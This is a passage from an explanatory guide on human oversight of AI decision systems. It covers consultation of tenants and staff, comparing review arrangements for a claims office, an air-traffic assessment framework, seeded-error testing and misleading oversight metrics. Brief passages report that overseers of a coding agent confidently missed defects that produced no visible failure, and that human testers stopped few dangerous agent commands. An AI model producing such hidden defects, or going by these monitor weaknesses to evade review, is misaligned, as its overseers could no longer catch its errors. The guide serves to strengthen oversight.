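People may also react differently to a real system than to one in a survey. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. But when people on an online work platform actually worked under one or the other, their motivation and how fair they found the treatment did not differ significantly. In other experiments the review covers, people reported lower status and more negative emotions under an AI manager, so experience doesn't always remove the objection.

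Opinions change over time as well. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared representative Swiss surveys from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% in early 2022 to 26% in mid-2023. These figures are too old to show current Swiss opinion, but the change gives an employer that consulted its staff two years ago reason to ask them again.

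### Whether a machine has to be safer than a person

People often tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a person. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a small, informal poll of 44 staff at a Danish radiology department. On average, they considered an error rate of 11.3% acceptable for humans reading knee X-rays, but only 6.8% for AI. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) describes similar findings for self-driving cars, from experiments where matching human safety was far from enough for public acceptance.

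Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* found it understandable that a radiologist might miss a cancer, because humans make mistakes, but most expected technology in health care to make none. Two of them made the stronger argument that a radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, whereas an AI with a fault could miss the same kind of cancer in every woman it screens.

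That is a good reason to demand more testing of a machine and a way to stop it quickly, but a weaker reason to demand a lower average error rate. In the earlier example, the association misses 15 hazards in every 1,000 reports without the system and 10 with it. If it refuses to switch until the system misses only 5, it accepts 5 extra missed hazards per 1,000 reports while it waits. It may decide to do so to keep its tenants' trust, but it should tell them that more hazards will be missed in the meantime.

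### Who takes the blame

Some people want a human in the process so that someone is answerable for the result. But that person can be blamed for an error they had no real chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *The Human Interface*, Johann Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes. People blamed the pilots until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

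The first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in 2018, is a more mixed case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time. It warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and might have seen the pedestrian without a warning. But the job required constant attention, the operator had had nothing to do for 19 minutes, and the company had a poor safety culture. Criminal liability fell on the operator, not Uber.

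Chiodo and colleagues argue that the way an organisation sets up the review affects how easily anyone can explain a result and who can be held responsible for it. They distinguish three set-ups, shown here for the repairs desk:

| Set-up | What the coordinator does | Explaining the result | Tracing responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the system's booking go ahead or stops it | Hardest, because the whole process is hidden | Easy: the coordinator either stopped it or didn't |
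| Endpoint action | Makes the final choice from the options the system offers | Slightly easier | Easy: the coordinator made the last choice |
| Involved interaction | Answers questions along the way, and the system uses the answers | Easiest, because each question reveals part of the process | Hard: the system and the coordinator both shaped the result |

Suppose the system asks the coordinator whether the building has gas heating and then whether the tenant is elderly, and rates the report as routine. A record of these questions helps explain the rating. But if the rating is wrong, it may be unclear whether the coordinator gave a mistaken answer, the system misused an answer, or the system failed to ask a question it should have. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

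That may be too strong, because they argue from the structure of the set-ups and don't measure how well investigators can trace errors. If the association keeps the coordinator's answers and the exact version of the system, it can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the rating changes. This won't settle every case, particularly if the system's results vary, but it would narrow the gap.

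A coordinator who approves a wrong booking leaves a clear record, which makes them easy to blame, but blaming them may be unfair if the screen showed nothing suspicious. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the human a scapegoat in any of the set-ups, unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent. They suggest learning from British asbestos cases. When courts couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, they divided liability in proportion to each employer's share of the exposure.

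Before any case reaches court, an employer can state in writing that it, not the reviewer, answers for errors the reviewer had no means of detecting. It can also record what was on the screen and how long the reviewer had to decide, so that investigators don't later look only at who clicked "approve". Staff should know these terms before they agree to become reviewers.

### Consulting the people affected

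HSE considers it crucial to involve workers and safety representatives, because employers are unlikely to control risks properly without their help. Its process for setting limits on hazardous substances in workplace air, as described in 2001, is a useful model. One committee examined the scientific evidence, and another weighed health against cost. Employers, employees and scientific experts sat on both. The public could then comment on the proposed limits, with the help of documents that explained the health effects and the basis for each figure.

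The housing association could separate facts from preferences in the same way. It would first ask coordinators and tenants how reports go wrong, since they know which faults people forget to mention and which buildings have old boilers. Then it would show them the best available figures and ask what they prefer. It should do both before it signs a contract, while it can still choose a different system or none.

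The association needs to include the people who would bear most of the errors among those it asks. Tenants who write in a second language are unlikely to answer a long online survey in English, so the association may have to ring them with an interpreter. Coordinators may not want to criticise a purchase their manager favours in their own names, but a union or safety representative can speak for them.

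Nearly everyone will say yes to "Do you want human oversight?" because the question mentions no drawback. The association will learn much more by asking "Would you wait until the next morning so that a person can check your booking?" It should also let people answer in their own words. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), some members of the public accepted the risks of AI legal advice on condition that a person checked it first, and a yes-or-no question would have missed that condition. After the consultation, the association should publish the main objections with its replies and say what it changed.

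### A sample statement

The statement below uses the invented figures for the repairs desk. The range for the coordinators' work comes from the cautious and optimistic detection rates estimated earlier, 22% and 80%.

> We are thinking of using a computer system to rate repair reports and book contractors. Our staff do this now, and in every 1,000 reports they treat about 15 dangerous faults as routine. **If the system works alone,** we expect that number to fall to about 10. We estimate that a mistake like this would kill a tenant about once in 13 years. Half of the mistakes would affect the one in ten tenants who write to us in a second language. You would get a booking within a minute, day or night. **If two coordinators check every booking,** we expect to miss between 2 and 8 dangerous faults in every 1,000 reports, but we have not tested this yet. The coordinators would also send about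 8 urgent visits that nobody needs. You would usually wait a few minutes longer during the day, and a report sent at night would wait until 9 a.m. on the next working day. The coordinators would cost £80,000 a year, or £4 for each home. Whichever we choose, you can ring the emergency line at any time and ask a person to look at your booking. If we miss a danger, the association is responsible. Please tell us by 30 June which option you prefer, what we have got wrong and what we have left out. We will publish our reply before we decide.

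All the error figures refer to the same 1,000 reports, so tenants can compare them without arithmetic. The statement includes the present arrangement because people need to know the current risk to judge a new one. It also identifies the coordinators' detection rate as a guess, so a tenants' group has a specific figure to challenge. The group could ask for a trial first, or propose a third option, such as having coordinators check only reports written in a second language.

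The choice of figures can easily mislead. The supplier could advertise a system as "95% accurate" while a union warns that the same system makes "750 dangerous mistakes a year", and both claims could be true. If the association lets the tenants' group and the coordinators' union edit the statement before it goes out, the statement is unlikely to include only one of these figures.

### When acceptance is manufactured or uninformed

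A sceptic could say that consultation only helps an organisation get the answer it wants, and there is evidence for this worry. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who read about the benefits of AI in routine government tasks trusted the government more than people who read about human officials did. Those who read about the tensions in handing tasks over to AI trusted it less. An organisation could therefore raise acceptance by choosing what to mention, without making anything safer.

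Laux points out that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers were only slightly less keen on a person deciding after AI screening than on a person deciding after AI suggestions. Many may not have noticed that, after screening, no person sees the applications the AI rejected.

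Continued use doesn't prove acceptance either. In the same experiment, 7.8% of the job seekers doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply to employers that use it. People who need a job or a home often can't realistically refuse.

Opposition can be just as uninformed. Only 21% of participants in the Australian screening survey already knew that two radiologists read each mammogram. Most didn't know that about eight or nine in 10,000 women with a clear result are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Someone who believes the present system misses nothing will naturally reject an AI that misses a few cancers.

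Organisations can reduce these problems by presenting the drawbacks alongside the benefits and checking that people understand both. For example, the association could ask tenants how many dangerous faults would get through under each option, and rewrite the statement if many get it wrong. It should not advertise its coordinators as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch. For people who remain unconvinced, being able to appeal or choose a human decision is more useful than having had a vote and lost.

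The organisation still influences the result of a consultation because it decides which options to offer. Some protections should therefore not depend on that result. If most tenants preferred instant bookings but the system kept missing gas leaks reported in a second language, the association would still have to fix that fault before letting the system work alone.

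## Comparing the options on safety, performance and output

Once an organisation knows which arrangements are lawful, how many errors its reviewers catch and what people will accept, it has to choose between the options. Adding up each option's advantages and disadvantages is a poor way to start, because it treats a broken law or a preventable death as one drawback among many. It is safer to eliminate options in this order:

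1. Discard those that break the law.
2. Discard those that exceed a safety limit.
3. Discard any option that is worse than another on safety, performance and output alike.
4. Trade off safety, performance and output among those that remain.

The organisation should first rule out options that are illegal or exceed the safety limit, because no saving can make up for either failure. It can then drop any option that is worse than another on every count, which doesn't require judging whether safety matters more than output. The last step is to choose among the remaining options, which requires deciding how much delay is acceptable to prevent one more error. If no option stays within the safety limit, the organisation should look for a different arrangement or not use the system, rather than raise the limit so that an option passes.

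*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order for AI agents. Its method, developed at the AI company Scale AI, keeps only the oversight arrangements that reach a required success rate and stay within any limit the organisation sets on severe losses. It then picks the cheapest of these. If none qualifies, the method does not support deployment at that standard.

### The trouble with a single score

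Many organisations would instead mark each option for safety, performance and output, weight the marks and add them up. Suppose the housing association weights safety at 40% and the other two at 30% each. Instant bookings by the system get 40 marks out of 100 for safety, 80 for performance and 100 for output, totalling 70 after weighting. Having a coordinator approve each booking gets 80, 80 and 30, totalling 65. Instant bookings win because their speed makes up for the gas leaks the system misses, even if it misses more than the association's limit allows.

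The result is also sensitive to the weights. If safety gets 50% of the weight and performance and output get 25% each, approval wins by 67.5 to 65. A manager who already prefers one option can easily find weights that favour it.

Multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for comparing options on several criteria, often produces a weighted score of this kind. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes using it to balance automation and human oversight, but leaves field testing to later research. A weighted score does less harm after the unlawful and unsafe options have been removed. Converting every error into money, as the claims office does, is also a form of weighting, so it too belongs after that step.

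### The claims office's three options

The hypothetical claims office decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 20 wrong. As before, a missed error or a false override costs $400, and a four-minute check costs $2. Reviewers who check everything catch half the errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions.

Suppose the office now widens its doubtful group from 100 claims to 150, which contain 14 of the 20 errors. It expects reviewers to catch 75% of those errors, because they see fewer claims and know that each one is doubtful. Suppose also that the law allows all three arrangements. An office in the EU would have to confirm this before letting software refuse claims by itself.

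| Daily result | No case review | Review all 1,000 claims | Review the 150 most doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 20 | 10 | 9.5 |
| False overrides | 0 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Correct final decisions | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Reviewers' time | None | 67 hours | 10 hours |
| Loss from missed errors | $8,000 | $4,000 | $3,800 |
| Loss from false overrides | $0 | $3,920 | $544 |
| Cost of checks | $0 | $2,000 | $300 |
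| **Total loss** | **$8,000** | **$9,920** | **About $4,640** |

Of the 9.5 errors missed under selective review, 3.5 are in doubtful claims that reviewers check and 6 are in claims nobody reads. Reviewing everything is worse than selective review in every row, so the office can rule it out without putting a dollar value on any row. Compared with no review, selective review takes ten hours of reviewers' time and reduces the daily loss by about $3,360.

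Checking 1,000 claims takes ten people working seven-hour days, so an office that orders full review but employs two reviewers will get a backlog or careless reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority work or adding reviewers. The office should therefore compare only arrangements it is willing to staff. Even selective review needs some spare reviewer time. Adding the random sample of 50 claims would cost about $230 a day more than it saves and keep two reviewers busy 95% of the time, so the office may need a third.

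### Changing the assumptions

The 75% detection rate is the least certain figure. If reviewers catch only 50% of the errors in the doubtful claims, selective review misses 13 errors and costs about $6,040. It is still the cheapest option, but it now misses more errors than full review, which misses 10. Selective review remains cheaper than no review as long as reviewers catch more than about 15% of the errors in the doubtful claims.

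The comparison may also understate how well full review can perform. If the screen marked the doubtful claims, reviewers who checked every claim might catch 75% of the errors in the marked ones. Full review would then miss 6.5 errors and cost $8,520, making it safer than selective review but nearly twice as expensive. The office would have to decide whether preventing three more errors a day is worth the extra money.

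The choice between full and selective review depends on how much harm each error does. If reviewers catch 50% of errors in every group and a false override still costs $400, full review prevents three more errors than selective review but costs $5,076 more in checks and false overrides. Full review becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than about $1,690.

Severe harm can therefore justify a check that would waste money on ordinary claims, even if the reviewers are mediocre. But this rarely means reviewing everything. For a typical claim outside the doubtful group, a check breaks even when an error would cost the same $1,690, so the office can add only the claims where an error would cost more. If 40 claims a day qualify, checking them takes less than three hours.

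The threshold also holds only if a false override costs $400. Full review produces about eight more false overrides than selective review and catches three more errors. A missed error therefore has to do at least 2.8 times as much harm as a false override for full review to be cheaper, even if reviewers are unpaid. If a reviewer's mistake can leave a family without money just as the system's mistake can, both costs rise together and full review never becomes cheaper.

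The cheapest option may not be safe either. Suppose four claims a day come from families whose homes have become uninhabitable, and the system wrongly refuses one in 200 of them. Over 250 working days, that is five families a year. If reviewers find these errors as often as the others, full review would leave 2.5 such families a year and selective review about 2.4. An office that had set a limit of one wrongly refused family a year would have to reject all three options. It could not see this from the average loss, because these five cases are among 5,000 wrong decisions the system makes each year.

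### Who bears the remaining errors

Two arrangements can miss the same number of errors but affect people very differently. When the system wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses money it can probably spare, whereas a claimant who is wrongly refused may miss a rent payment. The office should count these errors separately and check whether they fall mainly on one group. For example, if the system misreads translated documents with high confidence, selective review will hardly protect the people who sent them, although it halves the number of errors overall.

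It also matters whether anyone can correct an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system denied someone food, and no identifiable person had effective responsibility for the denial. Making a manager responsible on paper does not solve this problem if the manager does not understand the system and cannot change it.

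One remedy is to let the system pay claims but not refuse or reduce them. A person would decide every refusal, and most unreviewed errors would be overpayments, which the company that chose the system would bear. This takes more reviewing time and may attract false claims. It also works only if reviewers read the files rather than approve the system's proposed refusals without looking, as former Cigna employees said the company's doctors did.

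### Better software, narrower permissions or no AI

Comparing forms of review can distract an organisation from options that need less review. If a better version of the software made 10 errors a day instead of 20, the office would lose $4,000 a day with no review at all, less than it loses with selective review of the old version. Keeping selective review as well would cut the loss to about $2,770 a day, if the doubtful group still held 70% of the errors and reviewers still caught 75% of those. On these assumptions, the upgrade is worth up to about $1,870 a day.

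However, the reviewers may not catch the same share of the new version's errors. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) imagines several legal research systems whose drafts are checked by lawyers. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any lawyer can catch, while the stronger ones mostly leave out an important case, which nothing in the draft reveals. If the lawyers catch 90% of defects averaged across all the systems, that figure overstates the share they catch in the best systems' drafts.

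The choice of software also affects how much review an organisation needs. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence rating with its answer, and answers rated below a cut-off went to a clinician. The researchers chose the cut-offs using half the cases and tested them on the other half, with a target of 76% correct.

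Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. At 1,000 cases a day and four minutes a check, using Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4 would save clinicians more than six hours of work a day. GLM-5.2 seemed to need review for 10.9% of cases, but its estimated result of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out a shortfall, so it didn't qualify.

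No clinicians took part in this comparison. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they received, then calculated the lowest rate at which each arrangement would still work. That rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An employer can check whether its own staff meet such a minimum. The 90% assumption also limits how well any of the systems could perform, so a hospital that required 95% correct would have to reject them all. To reach 85% correct, every system needed a clinician for more than 90% of cases.

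An organisation can also narrow what the system may do, as the housing association could by lowering the spending cap. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes a proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that would initially limit how critical an AI system's role may be and prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn during use.

The comparison should also include not using AI. If adjusters decided all 1,000 claims themselves at 15 minutes each, their wages would come to $7,500 a day. That is more than the total loss under selective review, so not using AI would cost this office more even if the adjusters never made a mistake.

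The result is different for the four uninhabitable homes. An experienced adjuster who spent an hour on each without the system would cost $120 a day, or $30,000 a year. To stay within the limit of one family a year, the adjuster could wrongly refuse at most one claim in 1,000. The office should check old cases to see whether that is realistic. If it isn't, the office could reduce the harm from each error by paying for temporary accommodation until a second adjuster has read the file. An organisation can therefore leave AI out of a small part of its work and keep most of the benefit.

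### A full-scale assessment from aviation

The claims office has only a few quantities to compare. In air traffic control, an AI system can also change who is liable for a collision, how well staff keep their skills and how the airport copes with a breakdown. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), based on work at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes a method for comparing such different effects. The method assesses the AI together with the people, procedures and equipment around it.

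The framework covers ten performance areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and the effects on society and on the environment. Resilience is the ability to keep working through disturbances, and human factors include workload, trust and how well people understand the system. Assessors rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Strengths elsewhere can make up for a tolerable rating but not an unacceptable one, so high efficiency can't offset a serious danger as it can in a weighted score. Too many tolerable ratings can also rule out a design, but the framework sets no number, so assessors may disagree about how many is too many.

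Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for the single runway at Alicante Airport in Spain. ISA predicts when approaching aircraft will land and suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. The controller can follow the suggestion or ignore it, and no aircraft lands or takes off without the controller's clearance. The table shows the framework's seven steps.

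| Step | What it involved for ISA |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria | Compare seven of the ten areas with current operations |
| 2. Describe the whole working system | Cover controllers, pilots, procedures, software and displays |
| 3. Identify what can vary | Unusual winds, slow pilots, shift changes, a sudden breakdown |
| 4. Construct critical scenarios | A distracted controller misses a change in the suggested order |
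| 5. Assess each performance area | Workshops, expert reviews, simulator sessions and an interview with a director |
| 6. Evaluate the results together | Rate each area and look for conflicts between them |
| 7. Improve the assessment where it is too uncertain | Propose simulations in which ISA gives wrong advice |

The scenarios let assessors examine one event for several kinds of problem. In the table's example, ISA moves a departing aircraft ahead of an arriving one while the controller is looking at something else. The controller then follows the order on the screen and clears the departure late, so the arriving aircraft has to abandon its landing to avoid a collision. This is a safety problem, and it also raises questions about the display, the controller's reliance on ISA and who would be liable for a crash.

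When the evidence can't distinguish between two ratings, the assessors record both, such as "unacceptable or tolerable". This is more honest than recording one, because a single rating looks the same whether it is based on a thousand tests or a guess. If the uncertainty prevents a decision, they collect better evidence or send the design back.

The results then go back to the designers. If an area is rated unacceptable, they receive the scenarios and causes behind the rating and have to fix them without making other areas much worse. If the design passes, the assessors' assumptions can become requirements for the next stage. For example, if they assumed that a radio link fails at a certain rate, that rate would become the maximum allowed. Similarly, if the claims office chose selective review because it expected reviewers to catch 75% of errors, it should keep the arrangement only if they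 catch at least that many. The assessors may also conclude that the system isn't worth pursuing.

The team assessed ISA's first prototype in five areas, and each could have been anything from unacceptable to acceptable. By the final prototype, safety, resilience, human factors and accountability were at least tolerable, but responsibility and liability could still be unacceptable. Nobody had defined what the system's developers were responsible for, and a controller might be liable for the result of following wrong advice or ignoring good advice.

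The safety rating looks too high. Eight controllers used ISA in separate simulator sessions, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour, and valued it as an extra safety net. An earlier hazard workshop had recommended testing whether controllers would notice a wrong suggestion, but the sessions didn't do this. Controllers at the workshop believed they could make up for ISA's failures. Such confidence needs testing before it counts as evidence of safety, because Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

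Stroeve and colleagues concluded that ISA wasn't ready for operational trials. They recommended showing controllers how certain each suggestion is, training them to recognise conditions in which ISA is less reliable, and having them sometimes work without it to keep up their skills. ISA's developers and managers accepted all the recommendations.

The assessment also revealed a conflict that a study of efficiency alone could have missed. Controllers found ISA a little too cautious, and adapting it to each controller's style would probably speed up traffic. But that could also make ISA less useful as a safety net, complicate teamwork and increase liability if a controller chose smaller margins and an accident followed.

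This trial doesn't prove that the framework leads to safer designs. Its methods were mainly qualitative, and nobody has compared its results with those of other approaches. It also excludes systems that keep learning during use, and the team hasn't studied generative AI, so an employer would have to adapt the framework to assess a language model.

Smaller organisations can still use the quicker methods. The simulator study took eight people about 90 days, but five of the other six methods took a day or two each. In one of these, an interview, a director of the air traffic organisation imagined that a near miss involving ISA had reached the national media, and explained who would take charge and what evidence the organisation could produce. The director found gaps in the organisation's plans that nobody had considered. A claims manager could do the same exercise in an afternoon, starting from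 an imaginary newspaper report about a family whose fire claim the system had wrongly refused.

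## Testing the arrangement and changing it

The claims office's choice of selective review depends on the untested assumption that reviewers will catch 75% of the errors in the doubtful claims. The office can test the arrangement in stages, starting with one in which mistakes can't hurt anyone.

### From a trial run to full use

In a shadow run, the system works on real cases, but its results don't affect them. Staff keep deciding claims as before, while the software records what it would have decided. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British evaluation in which radiologists couldn't see the AI's output, so a mistake couldn't delay care or influence a diagnosis. The evaluators used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

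A shadow run can also reveal problems that don't show up in old cases. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which covers AI agents in smaller companies, lists missing data, fragile links between programs, needless escalations and hidden corrections by employees. For example, if an adjuster has been quietly fixing wrong policy numbers for years, the software will have trouble with the uncorrected numbers.

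*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance on such trials in health care. An organisation may therefore have to set the trial's length and pass mark itself, preferably before it sees any results. At 20 errors a day, the claims office would collect about 400 in 20 working days. To find them, an experienced adjuster has to settle every case where the software and the staff disagree. The adjuster should also read a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

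A shadow run doesn't test the reviewers, since nobody relies on the system's results. It is also a limited test of agents. Chatrath and colleagues point out that saved runs are enough to test a review of finished work, but not a review that changes what the agent does next. To test that kind of review, the organisation has to run or simulate the whole process.

The next test compares the system alone, people alone, and both together on claims whose correct decision the office already knows. No reviewer should see the same claim twice. The office should record each kind of error, false overrides, and review time. For hospitals, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* adds to these measures any extra investigations that result from using the AI.

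Small differences take many cases to detect. The office expects selective review to raise correct decisions from 98.0% to 98.9%. If it uses different claims for each arrangement, it needs nearly 3,000 per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Using the same claims for both reduces the number to about 1,100, because only the decisions that reviewers change affect the comparison. The office should fix its cut-off for "doubtful" before the test. If it adjusts the cut-off until the results look good, it will need new claims to test the final cut-off fairly.

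The next step is a limited release, in which the system's decisions take effect but only for part of the work. IMDA suggests restricting who uses an agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did all three when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. It gave them only to its own employees, blocked connections to outside tools and kept them away from critical systems. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested a safer way to connect the tools. It then started extending the assistants to other agencies.

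*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against full deployment until engineers have tested both the monitoring and the means of switching back. To switch back, the claims office also needs enough adjusters who can still decide claims without the software.

### Seeded errors

People may work more carefully in a test than on an ordinary afternoon. Seeded errors, known wrong cases placed among real ones, measure the detection rate during normal work. Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

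The number of seeded errors an organisation needs depends on how precise the answer must be. For 95% confidence, it is approximately:

1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*²

where *d* is the detection rate and *m* is the acceptable margin of error. With a detection rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 96. If the claims office seeds 1% of its 150 daily reviews, or 1.5 a day, it needs 64 working days, about three months. A margin of 5 points would take 384 seeded errors and more than a year.

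If the reviewers catch 48 of the 96 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, and the office has to give up its assumption of 75%. Selective review would still be cheaper than no review, but reviewers would miss more errors than the office had assumed. The estimate also applies only to the kind of error the office seeded, so wrong refusals and wrong payments need separate tests.

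The office could finish sooner by seeding more cases. Airports typically add threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. But people notice more errors when errors are common, so heavy seeding can overstate how well reviewers would do without it. At the repairs desk, where the system underrates three hazards a day, three seeded ones a day would double the number the coordinators see. The extra alertness helps while the seeding continues, but the association can't assume it will last if the seeding stops.

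Airport rules are a good guide to placing test cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its 2019 wording, forbids warning the officer that a false image is coming and requires that the threats not always appear in the same place. If the machine shows a picture of a whole bag, the officer should not see the same picture again within 12 months. A message afterwards tells the officer about the planted threat, and later training addresses weaknesses found in the results.

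A missed seeded error must also do no harm, so the claims office should build its seeded cases from closed claims, with the names changed, and have the software remove each one before a letter or payment goes out. Seeded errors must not cause reviewers to miss real ones either. At the airport studied by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, officers who spotted a planted threat had to examine the bag again without it, in case it also contained a real one.

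Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who did well on the planted images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the method measures something useful. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats. Some planted images look artificial, and officers may learn to recognise them. Real mistakes from the shadow run will therefore make better seeded errors than ones a manager invents.

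Judging an individual takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. On average, an officer had to see 125 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person. If the claims office's two reviewers share 1.5 seeded errors a day, each would need more than a year to see 214. The office should tell its reviewers that it seeds errors and use the early results to improve the arrangement, not to discipline anyone.

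To measure false overrides, the test also needs cases that the system got right, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Overturning every rating they disagreed with would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

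### Measures that mislead

Seeded errors take months to give an answer, so managers often watch figures they already have. The most common is the override rate, the share of results that reviewers reject or change. IMDA warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. It may also signal a good system, as the claims office's 150 doubtful claims illustrate:

| Situation | Override rate | Seeded errors caught | Wrong decisions left, of 150 |
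|---|---|---|---|
| 14 errors, attentive reviewers | 7.9% | 75% | 4.9 |
| 14 errors, inattentive reviewers | 2.8% | 20% | 12.6 |
| Better system with 4 errors, attentive reviewers | 3.0% | 75% | 2.5 |

The override rate is almost the same in the last two rows, although inattentive reviewers leave five times as many decisions wrong. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

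Review times are also ambiguous. IMDA treats short times as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue, and nobody can read a long file in two seconds. But an experienced adjuster may be fast and accurate, and a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the file open during a break. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

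Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide, so asking whether they feel in control won't reveal the defects they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that couldn't expose them.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's. This is worth doing, but a reviewer may stand out because they are the only one reading the files.

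The office should also count the harm that later comes to light through appeals, complaints and accidents. Because these figures arrive late and leave out people who never complain, such as overpaid claimants, the office has to read all the measures together. A low override rate is reassuring if reviewers catch most seeded errors, take long enough to read the files and few of their decisions are overturned on appeal. If they miss most seeded errors, the low rate is a cause for concern, even if nobody has complained yet.

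### Testing for legal compliance

A regulator or auditor may ask for proof that oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments:

| Test | What happens | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An auditor confirms that reviewers have had training and have a stop button | Low | An organisation can tick every box with reviewers who catch nothing |
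| Test of reviewers | Reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they detect and correctly override | High, because it needs research skills and staff time | The result may not apply to other work, or after a change of system or staff |
| Experiment comparing designs | Researchers compare reviewers who have different explanations, training or working conditions | Higher, because it needs several groups | One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion |
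| Meta-analysis | Researchers combine the results of many experiments | High for researchers, low for an employer that uses the result | The average may not fit a particular workplace |

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Seeded errors would help because they test reviewers during normal work and cost far less than a separate experiment. A small firm could use a checklist to assess reviewers' training and authority, and seeded errors to test whether they detect mistakes.

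Some requirements are hard to test by any method. Researchers can count missed errors only if they know the right answer, and people define fairness in several ways that can't all be satisfied at once. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Writing down the definition of an error and the pass mark before the test makes such a defence harder.

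### What should loosen or tighten oversight

The organisation should decide in advance which events will change the level of oversight. After a good quarter, managers will want fewer checks, and after a scandal they will want more, whether or not more checks would help. The claims office could adopt these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors show a detection rate clearly below 75% | Give each reviewer fewer claims and compare the options again |
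| More than 2.9% of the unreviewed claims of one type turn out to be wrong | Send every claim of that type to a reviewer |
| The supplier releases a new model version | Repeat the shadow run, and take new seeded errors from the new version's mistakes |
| The insurer adds a new kind of policy or raises the payment limit | Have adjusters decide the affected claims until the system passes the tests |
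| A serious incident occurs | Stop the system from deciding similar claims that day, then investigate |
| One type of claim stays well below the agreed error rate for two full test periods | Review fewer claims of that type, but keep the random sample and the seeded errors |

The error rate in the second row is the office's earlier break-even point. The office should require more evidence to loosen oversight than to tighten it, because a missed error is far worse for this office than an unnecessary check.

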